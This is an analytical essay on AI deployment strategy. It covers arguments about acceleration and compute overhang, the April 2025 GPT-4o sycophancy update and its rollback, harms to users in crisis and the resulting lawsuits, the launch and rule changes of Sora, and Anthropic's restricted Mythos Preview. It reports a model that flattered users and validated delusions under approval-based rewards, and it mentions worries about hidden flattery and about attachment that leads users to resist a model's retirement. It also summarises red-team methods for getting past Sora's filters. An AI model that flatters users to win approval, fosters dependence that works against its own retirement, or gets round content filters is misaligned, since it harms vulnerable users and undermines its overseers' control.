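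Alexander doubts that anyone can keep such a lead. DeepMind thought it was establishing one, but OpenAI caught up. Within months of OpenAI's advances in language models, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable systems. Small start-ups soon matched its image generator, DALL-E. He concludes that each advance moved the whole field forward without giving anyone a commanding position.

Another argument, which he calls the fire alarm, is that a frightening but survivable accident might unite governments behind serious action. Such an accident would help more if it came five years before the most dangerous systems than five months before, so speeding up early progress could do more good than harm if it lengthens that interval. But this depends on governments reacting sensibly to the scare, and people had mostly laughed off Bing's threats.

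All of this means giving up time now to gain time later, which can be worthwhile. Suppose that a year of research on nearly dangerous AI is worth four years of research on chatbots. If early releases shortened the time available by 12 years, as the Metaculus dates would imply if acceleration explained the whole change, they must add at least three years at the end to make up for the loss. Alexander thinks this works only if the early speed really produces the later delay, the later time is worth enough more, and companies that raced for years stop racing when the most money is at stake. Safety researchers had also told him that existing models gave them more than enough to study. One said the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing to experiment on.

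OpenAI's charter promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander called the clause a great start and asked who would judge the odds. The clause may have been weaker than he knew. According to the *New Yorker* investigation, Dario Amodei had discovered before he left OpenAI that a deal with Microsoft let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. He said that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". By the magazine's account, Altman first denied that the provision existed. Altman says he does not remember the exchange.

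Society never fully adapts to anything, so Alexander's own rule, taken literally, would forbid almost any release after the first. A company that followed it alone would soon be waiting while others released their models. More practically, he suggests that OpenAI say in advance what would make it change course and what it would then do. This is a much weaker requirement than full adaptation, but Altman's plan did not meet it.

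### Overhang and the developers' own spending

Altman argued for starting early because holding back would leave an overhang of unused computing power that someone could suddenly exploit. Alexander makes a stronger version of this argument. People might cope with an AI somewhat cleverer than themselves but not with one vastly cleverer, so they need as long as possible between the two. If researchers have already found the best methods, the only way to make AI much more capable is to buy more computers, which is slow and conspicuous. A company that has just spent $100 million on computers needs time to raise $1 billion for the next set. If researchers have held back, an AI might discover the better methods itself and improve very quickly on existing hardware.

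The part about hardware assumes that the world's supply of suitable computers grows at about the same rate whether or not anyone releases impressive AI. Developers' actions after ChatGPT make this assumption look weak. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* described Altman's vision of a chip venture with $5 trillion to $7 trillion of investment. By the autumn of 2025 OpenAI had committed to building computing capacity worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though its annual revenue was about $13 billion, according to CSET. Much of this hardware would not exist without the demand for AI that products like ChatGPT revealed.

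An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that without an AI boom, the computing power available to developers would grow by 40 percent a year. If they all paused for five years and then resumed, they would have about 5.4 times as much as before and could use it all at once. Now suppose instead that successful products attract enough investment to triple the available computing power each year. No overhang ever builds up, but after five years developers have 243 times as much. Progress is smoother in the second case and goes much further. A legislature that needed those five years to prepare would be better off with the pause, even with the sudden jump at the end.

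OpenAI's defenders can reply that the money was also available. Whoever first showed that chatbots could attract hundreds of millions of users would have started the same rush, perhaps when chips were better and each dollar bought more. That is possible, but spending can increase computing power only as fast as people can build chip factories, data centres and power stations. A later rush would still have taken years and been visible to outsiders, quite unlike the sudden advance that Altman described.

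The part of the argument about methods is stronger. Software improvements need no construction, and one laboratory can make them in secret. If years of neglected research left many such improvements undiscovered, somebody could later find them in quick succession. This is a reason to do research early, but it doesn't directly support releasing the results to the public. Release matters here only because revenue from products pays for the research, and that revenue also pays for new hardware.

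Altman's 2023 plan contains a more direct remedy, an agreement among the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models. OpenAI wrote that such an agreement might be important at some point, but it did not promise to limit its own spending alone. A company mainly worried about overhang would have had a strong interest in reaching that agreement before it ordered the hardware, yet the leading developers did not begin calling publicly for a slower pace until 2026.

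Another kind of overhang gives OpenAI some support. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote of GPT-4's "capability overhang" in a passage that Willison quotes. He meant that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what GPT-4 could do when it came out, and that people would discover this together over the following years. If he was right, no amount of private testing could have replaced release, but it is also true that nobody knew all the possible misuses when OpenAI released the model, and that its successors would arrive before people had found them all.

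### Whether a public that uses AI can govern it

OpenAI's other main defence is that people need experience of AI before they can govern it. According to the profile *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, Altman had "zero regrets" about ChatGPT. He thought releasing it had been a great public service, and contrasted it with building the technology in private. The Decoder made a similar point for Microsoft after the trouble with Bing, suggesting that the launch of a flawed chatbot might help to get rules for AI written sooner. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had written that technologies like AI require "new rules of the road".

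Public attention changed quickly. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, thousands of people had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In June 2023 the European Parliament added rules for such models to its draft AI law, and in November the British government held an international summit on the most advanced AI. Politicians might have done some of this anyway, since the European Union was already working on its law before ChatGPT. But a summit of that kind seems unlikely to have happened if only researchers had seen the technology.

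This is better evidence for OpenAI's position than anything in the overhang argument, and people could not have learned it from laboratory testing. But the European rules for general-purpose models came slowly. They began to apply in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later.

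## GPT-4o in 2025: a flawed update and a slower harm

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, from 13 May 2024 until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025 (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI kept changing the model during that time through further post-training. In late April 2025, one of these updates made it flatter users and agree with them far too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

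OpenAI reversed the update within days. It was much slower to deal with another harm, which affected people who became emotionally dependent on the chatbot, or who confided in it while suicidal or losing touch with reality. It did not publish estimates of how many users might be in these situations until October 2025.

### Five days in April

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It then watched early usage and user feedback for two days. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

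The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the explanation OpenAI published on 29 April. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it, so users had to work out for themselves that the model was different. OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up.

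### How separate improvements made a worse model

OpenAI's short explanation was that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called this "paper thin". OpenAI published a longer explanation on 2 May that covered more of the mechanism.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, as it had for InstructGPT, but the reward now combined many signals, such as whether an answer was correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

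An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer three points higher. If user feedback has 20 percent of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.2 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3). Now suppose that two changes each add 4 percentage points to that weight. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.04 points, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.12, so an engineer who tested each change separately would have missed the problem.

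OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. Its offline tests, which used fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the new version.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No release test measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI therefore had to weigh its testers' unease against good results from automated tests and A/B tests, and it chose to release the update. It later called this "the wrong call". Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting these results over its testers.

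The *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and gave a stronger account of the internal warnings. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about that spring's model, but OpenAI overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

OpenAI drew its usual lesson, that real-world use reveals problems its tests miss. But its own staff had sensed that something was wrong before the release. The public's complaints seem to have persuaded OpenAI to act when its testers' feelings had not.

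### Why user approval was a poor signal

User ratings work well as a warning when users dislike a fault. Someone whose chatbot invents a train time will be annoyed and may press thumbs-down. But someone whose chatbot tells him he was right in a quarrel with his sister has no reason to complain, and he may be the person least able to tell that the answer was bad. Ratings also leave out his sister, who might know.

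Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports two experiments in which people who had used a sycophantic AI were more likely to think they were in the right, and less likely to say they should apologise or change their behaviour. They were also more likely to say they would use the AI again. A company that treats returning users as a sign of quality would therefore see sycophancy as an improvement, despite the harm.

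More data does not correct an error that always points the same way, such as a short test missing a slow harm. If OpenAI had run its April trial on a hundred times as many people, it would have known more precisely how much they liked the update, but it would still have missed any harm that took longer than the trial to appear.

Users did complain within two days, but complaints provide different information from ratings. An A/B test averages the reactions of people who mostly don't know that anything has changed, whereas one person who notices the flattery and dislikes it can post an example for others to recognise. A few hundred such people would hardly change the average, but they could make the fault obvious to everyone.

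### What OpenAI promised, and what GPT-5 showed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would:

- treat problems of behaviour, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good
- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes offer a new version first to volunteers, in what it called an alpha phase
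- improve its offline tests and A/B tests, and check more carefully whether models follow the Model Spec, its written rules for how they should behave
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

GPT-5 came out 15 weeks after the faulty update. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company trained it to be less sycophantic. On an offline test where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early trials on real traffic, sycophancy was 69 percent less common in conversations with free users and 75 percent less common with paying ones. GPT-5 was compared with the GPT-4o then in use, so it improved on the ordinary model as well as on the version OpenAI had withdrawn.

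OpenAI made these measurements itself, and it also used a sycophancy score as a reward in GPT-5's training. If the test scores answers in a similar way, part of the gain may come from GPT-5 having learned to avoid what the scorer penalises. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz agreed that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o but thought it "still isn't great". The piece also raises the longer-term worry that training against flattery people can recognise may produce flattery they can't, which would be more dangerous. Researchers had told Fortune (2025) in May that the whole industry had the problem and that fully solving it would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

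Still, in under four months, a fault in one model led to a new test and to different training for the next generation. Iterative deployment can't be expected to handle a fault in the product much better than this.

### Users in crisis

OpenAI had signs of the slower harm well before April 2025. Adler recalled warnings from 2021 about attachment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that a new voice feature in May 2024 prompted the company's first study of how the chatbot affected users. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Such cases began before the April update, which made them worse.

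The *New York Times* later found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Case reports like these can suggest a problem, but they can't show how common it is.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gave the company's estimates. The last column applies them to about 800 million weekly users, the figure in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

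| What the conversation may indicate | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

(The rows overlap, because one person can show several signs. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs, while the share of messages also counts implicit ones.)

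OpenAI got these numbers by writing detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, having outside mental health experts review its definitions, and searching its traffic for matches. It warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in method can change the results considerably.

False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose, with invented error rates, that 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A tool that detects 90 percent of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users would find 630 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. Without a correction, the estimate would be more than twice the true figure. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false positives to detect enough of the real cases. The estimate can also be too low, because people may hide their distress or express it in ways that no guide covers.

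Even perfect counts wouldn't show how much harm ChatGPT does. Some people in any large population are suicidal or psychotic, and some of them may have found the chatbot helpful. To estimate its effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who used different models or none, or follow the same people over time. OpenAI's figures cover a single period, so they don't show whether crises became more common after GPT-4o's launch or during the April update.

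### A test that came after the release

OpenAI's response to the slower harm also shows a gap in the reforms it promised in May. It said then that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process, and this was still true when it released GPT-5 to everyone in August.

On 3 October OpenAI replaced the August version of GPT-5 with one trained to handle such conversations better. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the two on tests created after the August version came out. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27 to 93 percent in conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and from 51 to 98 percent in conversations about emotional reliance. OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the results overstate how often the August version failed in ordinary use.

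Clinicians found a smaller but substantial improvement. They reviewed more than 1,800 answers and judged that the October model gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o, depending on the subject. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, which limits how precisely anyone can score these conversations.

OpenAI then made the tests part of its standard review before release. GPT-5.1, the next version, did slightly worse than the October model on mental health but still better than the August one, and OpenAI released it anyway. Regular testing can reveal a decline, but somebody still has to decide how large a decline is acceptable. Outsiders can't easily judge that decision because, as Willison complained, the company disclosed "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contain.

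### Days for one fault, years for the other

OpenAI recognised the fault in its April update two days after it finished the release. It published its mental health estimates 17 months after releasing GPT-4o and almost three years after releasing ChatGPT.

The April fault was easier to find because it affected all users at once, began on a particular day, and produced examples that anyone could post. It was also easier to fix, because OpenAI could go back to a recent version without the fault. Signs of psychosis or mania, by contrast, appear in private conversations, among about one in 1,400 users each week. The problem has no starting date, and no earlier version of ChatGPT is known to be free of it.

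A small trial would not have helped much. Among 10,000 users, about seven would show these signs in a given week. If a new model raised the rate by half, there would be ten or eleven, and OpenAI could not tell that increase from chance. This is the strongest argument for learning from wide release, because some harms are too rare to measure any other way. But a company learns from mass use only if it monitors that use, and OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users before it built the tools to count these conversations. The *New York Times* found that the company had not seen how widespread they were.

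### Why attachment made GPT-4o hard to withdraw

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Many of them protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought the model back for paying customers.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13 percent described relying on it for work or other tasks. Some people grieved for a companion with its own name. Others had spent months learning how to get good results from the model. Of the posts that mentioned losing the choice of model, 28 percent made claims about users' rights, compared with 15 percent of the other posts. The sample came from only 381 accounts, all writing in English, so it can't show what most users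 thought.

The April rollback was easy partly because users had lived with the update for only a few days and got back a model they knew. In August, OpenAI took away a model that some people had used for 15 months. The company had the same technical control in both cases, but users lost more in August, so OpenAI came under more pressure. In Gans's terms, a product can become less reversible even if nobody publishes its weights.

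Some of the people a model harms may also be among its most determined defenders. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety problem. But people who relied on GPT-4o for creative work, or who thought GPT-5 was a poor replacement, had ordinary reasons to object. Abrupt withdrawal can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Lai suggests that companies plan for a model's retirement with archives, optional continued access, or ways to carry parts of the relationship over to its successor.

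OpenAI tried a partial withdrawal in September. GPT-4o remained available, but OpenAI could switch a conversation to another model when the subject became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. According to Wu, who analysed 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, changes of this kind drew further complaints.

The final retirement was more gradual. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. Only paying customers could choose it, so if that figure covers all users, it understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who had the option. Business customers could keep it in their customised chatbots until 3 April, and a version from November 2024 was still available to developers in August 2026.

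OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more warmth and more control over tone. The company had also learned from the release that users in distress needed a chatbot that encouraged them to turn to other people, which is hard to reconcile with the protesting users' wish for one that felt more like a friend. The Decoder notes that OpenAI still treated returning users as a key measure of success.

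### The lawsuits

Families of users who died have asked courts to decide what OpenAI should have known and done. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed any harm on his misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. By June 2026, the company faced at least 18 related suits in a coordinated California proceeding, and Florida had become the first US state to sue it, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. Some of the complaints allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week before GPT-4o's launch.

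Another case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that GPT-4o reinforced his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes a ruling of 13 April 2026 that let this suit continue alongside a separate one on behalf of his mother's estate. The judge did not rule on whether the chatbot had caused either death. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT two months before the ruling.

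Lawsuits can uncover internal records that outside researchers never see, and a large award could change how a company weighs user growth against safety. But by the time a case is heard, the company may have replaced the model several times. The court also has to decide whether the model caused one person's harm, which OpenAI's estimates don't establish for the millions of people they cover.

Newer claims concern deaths after GPT-4o's retirement. In October 2026, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT reinforced dark ideas about life and death over three months, and that OpenAI did not alert them after he asked the chatbot about ending his life.

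## Sora from 2024 to 2026: public preview, release and changes of rule

Sora was OpenAI's video generator. It turned a typed description into a short clip, which was silent in the first version and had sound and speech in the second. Sora could harm people who had never used it, because a convincing fake can hurt the person it shows. OpenAI could only partly protect them, and lawmakers, social media platforms, film studios and families had to do the rest. This makes Sora a good test of what Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation.

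OpenAI gave these institutions an unusually long warning. On 15 February 2024 it published sample clips up to a minute long but let almost nobody use the model. In the announcement, *Sora*, OpenAI said it was showing its work early to get feedback from outsiders and give the public "a sense of what AI capabilities are on the horizon". The app that brought Sora to a mass audience came more than 19 months later.

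The announcement also described safeguards that OpenAI planned to have in place before any release, including software that would reject prompts asking for a celebrity's likeness or other people's intellectual property.

### Ten months with testers and artists

OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes what the company learned from two groups that used Sora before its release. One group was red-teamers in nine countries, who tried to make Sora produce forbidden material between September and December 2024 and tested more than 15,000 generations. They found that a medical or science-fiction setting weakened the safeguards against sexual content. They could also feed the most worrying clip that Sora had allowed back into it and develop the clip into something that no single prompt would have produced. OpenAI used these findings to strengthen its filters before the public had access.

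The other group consisted of more than 300 artists, designers and film-makers, who made over 500,000 requests in nine months. They found that a visible watermark got in the way of their work, so OpenAI let paying users download clips without one. Those clips still carried C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of a file's origin that is stored in the file itself. As video makers, the artists could not speak for people who later have to judge whether a clip is real.

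On 9 December 2024 OpenAI released Sora Turbo, a faster version of Sora, to paying ChatGPT users outside the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) said that releasing it then would "give society time" to work out norms and safeguards with the company. Only a small pilot group could upload pictures of people. According to VentureBeat, many competitors already offered AI video by then, so OpenAI's caution had delayed only its own product.

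### Sora 2 and its new rules

On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2 along with a social app with a feed of short AI videos. OpenAI's whole staff had received the app only a week earlier. Users could record their face and voice once and then let friends put them into clips. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) compared the first Sora to GPT-1 and said the company was now "jumping straight to" something like GPT-3.5. This is an odd claim from a company whose safety argument depends on small steps, although Sora Turbo had been available between the first Sora and Sora 2.

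People needed an invitation to use the app, and OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) presents this limit as part of iterative deployment. The limit didn't keep the trial small for long. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025) reports one million downloads in less than five days. A download did not guarantee access, but daily users also peaked at around a million shortly after the launch, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

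OpenAI had tested its safeguards on thousands of prompts that red-teamers had written to get around them. It ran the prompts through a version of the model that did not refuse, graded the resulting videos, and checked which ones its filters would have stopped. The filters caught 95.1 to 99.7 percent of the unsafe videos, depending on the category, and wrongly blocked about 1 to 5 percent of the harmless ones.

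These are good scores for a single attempt, but users can try again. The lowest score was for violence and gore, where about one unsafe video in 20 got through. If each attempt had the same independent chance, someone who tried 14 times would have about an even chance of getting an unsafe video through. The published tests covered only nudity, self-harm, violence, political persuasion and extremism. They did not cover copyrighted characters or insulting portrayals of the dead, which caused much of the trouble that followed. OpenAI had similarly released the flattering GPT-4o update that April without a test for sycophancy.

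In the case of copyright, though, OpenAI had also changed its mind about what to allow.

| Date | Copyrighted characters | Living people | Dead public figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 (planned) | Reject prompts that ask for them | Reject prompts for celebrities | No separate rule |
| December 2024 | Rewrite prompts to make branded objects generic | Remove public figures' names from prompts; limit uploads of people to a pilot | No separate rule |
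| 30 September 2025 | Allow unless the owner opts out | Block unless the person consents | Allow |
| 3 October 2025 | Promise owners control closer to opt-in | No change | No change |
| 16 October 2025 | No change | No change | Block Martin Luther King Jr.; let other estates ask for the same |

OpenAI may have carried a lesson from one version of Sora to the next in its rule for living people. After the small pilot with uploaded pictures, it gave everyone a similar feature but required a recording from the person depicted, who could later withdraw permission. OpenAI then relaxed this rule. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that users could upload pictures of other people after attesting that those people had agreed. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos, but it now relied on the uploader to report consent truthfully.

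### The first weeks of the app

OpenAI began telling studios and talent agencies about the opt-out rule only about a week before the launch, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters summarised. *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025) explains that copyright owners had to submit a separate request for each character or flag individual videos, and could not ask OpenAI to protect all their work at once.

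Within days, users' videos included a Nazi SpongeBob and a criminal Pikachu, according to *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama* (Field, 2025). Music Business Worldwide reported that WME, one of Hollywood's largest talent agencies, had told OpenAI that all its clients were opting out. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said in CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that many of the cartoon videos would infringe copyright and that OpenAI was inviting lawsuits.

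Altman changed course on 3 October, three days after the launch. In *Sora update #1*, he promised owners more detailed control over their characters, similar to the opt-in rule for living people, and offered to share revenue with those who wanted people to use their characters. He told readers to expect "some good decisions and some missteps", and said the company would try to fix the missteps very quickly.

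People who had died had no such protection. Users made realistic videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, fleeing the police and saying racist things, according to WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’*. His daughter Bernice King objected to the videos, as Gutierrez (2025) reported, and the daughter of the actor Robin Williams publicly asked people to stop making videos of her father. On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that the app would no longer generate his likeness. OpenAI said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that families should ultimately have control, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*.

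iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months* treats the videos of King and Williams as evidence that users could easily evade the app's safeguards. But *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a critical essay from the University of Miami's law review, says that OpenAI allowed depictions of celebrities who were no longer alive. Its appeal to free speech supports this reading. The filters may well have failed in other cases, but with King they seem to have done what OpenAI intended, and the company then found that it couldn't defend the result.

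### What others had ready

The preview gave the studios 19 months' notice that realistic AI video was coming. But OpenAI had also said at the time that Sora would refuse requests for their characters, so they had little reason to prepare for an opt-out system. They got about a week's notice of that system, which was the rule that affected them most. A preview helps institutions prepare only if it also gives them a fair idea of the terms of release.

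The Take It Down Act became law in the United States on 19 May 2025, 15 months after the Sora preview and four months before Sora 2. The act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had a year to set up a procedure, so the removal requirement took effect on 19 May 2026, 23 days after OpenAI closed the Sora app.

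The law covers sexual deepfakes, a serious harm that OpenAI had tried to block since Sora's first release. It does not cover videos like the one of King robbing a shop, which filled the news in October 2025. People could make fake nude pictures with other tools long before Sora, so Congress would probably have acted without the preview.

Platforms moved faster on labels. In May 2024, three months after the preview, TikTok began reading C2PA metadata to automatically label videos made with other companies' AI tools. Sora's clips carried this metadata when the product came out in December, so the two systems were compatible. Sora 2 added a moving watermark to clips downloaded from the app or website.

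These labels work best when nobody is trying to deceive. A screen recording loses the original file's metadata, and someone can crop or blur a watermark. Metadata also helps viewers only if each platform checks for it and shows them what it finds. As more honest creators label their videos, viewers may assume that an unlabelled clip is real, which helps anyone who has removed the label.

Two companies with intellectual property to defend and the money for lawyers had more effect on Sora than either of these measures. Both were reacting to a product already in public use. The celebrity-video company Cameo won a legal challenge that forced OpenAI to rename the app's "cameos" feature. Disney instead negotiated a deal with OpenAI that included a licence for its characters and a planned investment of $1 billion.

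### Who paid for the lesson

Altman defended the launch as a way of learning. He wrote that OpenAI had discussed copyright at length beforehand, but with a product out "we can do more than just theorize" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *OpenAI announces sweeping new copyright rule for Sora 2*). The quick correction supports him. OpenAI took about nine months to find the abuse in AI Dungeon, but with Sora it took only three days to announce a new approach to copyright and 16 to block videos of King. It could act this quickly because Sora ran on OpenAI's own servers. Disney's deal also suggests that some owners were willing to license their characters, which OpenAI might not have learned by discussing a product nobody had used.

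Critics object to who bore the burden. OpenAI kept the publicity from the launch, while studios and families had to look for offending videos and ask the company to act. Futurism's *Opting In to Opt Out* argues that the damage was done before Altman changed the policy, because famous characters had already helped take the app to the top of Apple's download chart. It also cites a *Hollywood Reporter* investigation in which talent agencies accused OpenAI of "purposely misleading" them by telling some rights owners that they had to opt out and others the opposite.

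The critics have the better argument on copyright. OpenAI had itself listed the missing safeguard in February 2024, and it could have predicted, without releasing the app to a million users, that studios would object to videos of SpongeBob as a Nazi. It could also have consulted King's estate beforehand about the rule on depicting dead people. OpenAI did learn from the launch how many people wanted such videos and which ones they would make, but it could have learned much of that from a trial limited to willing participants and licensed characters.

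The economic models of learning by release leave out this question of consent. Gans's planner considers only total welfare, so who gets hurt doesn't affect the result. Sora's users chose to join, but the app also affected people who hadn't, such as King's children. As with GPT-4o, users' approval didn't reflect the views of people affected by a harmful answer or video, so OpenAI had to rely on complaints, which favours people the company can't easily ignore. AP reported in *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) that OpenAI restricted videos of public figures only after an outcry from estates and an actors' union. A family whose dead relative was not famous would have found it much harder to get the same attention.

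### The end of the app

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. It shut the app and website on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the last day developers could use the API. A spokesperson said in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) that the research team would continue to work on simulating the physical world for robotics.

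OpenAI seems to have closed Sora mainly for financial reasons. It was losing about $1 million a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, and its daily users had fallen to less than half their peak. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, says Sora used too much computing power. Altman told employees that closing it would free resources for the company's next models.

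MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) adds that the new restrictions had reduced interest in the app. If so, OpenAI had a commercial reason to launch with loose rules and tighten them later. But according to iAfrica's figures, downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November, after the October changes, and fell to 1.1 million in February, so the restrictions were probably not the main cause of the decline.

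Closing the service did not remove the videos that people had already copied elsewhere. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre collected criticism that people harmed by such videos still had no means of redress. OpenAI said it would permanently delete the data associated with people's use of Sora. If that includes the records its internal tool uses to recognise Sora videos, disputed clips will become harder to trace. Google and xAI went ahead with their own video generators, and The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that OpenAI wants to bring Sora back.

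## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: defenders get access first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to offer to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their code before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic wanted these organisations to have months to prepare, with the model's help, whereas film studios had only about a week to prepare for Sora 2's copyright rule.

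### Why Anthropic held the model back

In a few weeks of testing, Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's developers don't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

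The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Somebody with little skill could use a model that completes an attack, because it doesn't need an expert to help when it gets stuck halfway. Mowshowitz had this kind of change in mind when he warned that gradual progress can have abrupt effects.

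Defenders need the same skill as attackers, because both have to find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it. Anthropic also expected other developers to reach this level soon. It had chosen not to release its first Claude model in 2022, but withholding Mythos Preview from everyone would not have helped anyone fix their software.

### Who had access, and on what terms

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and launched it with 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model for defensive work, such as scanning code and staging attacks on their own systems.

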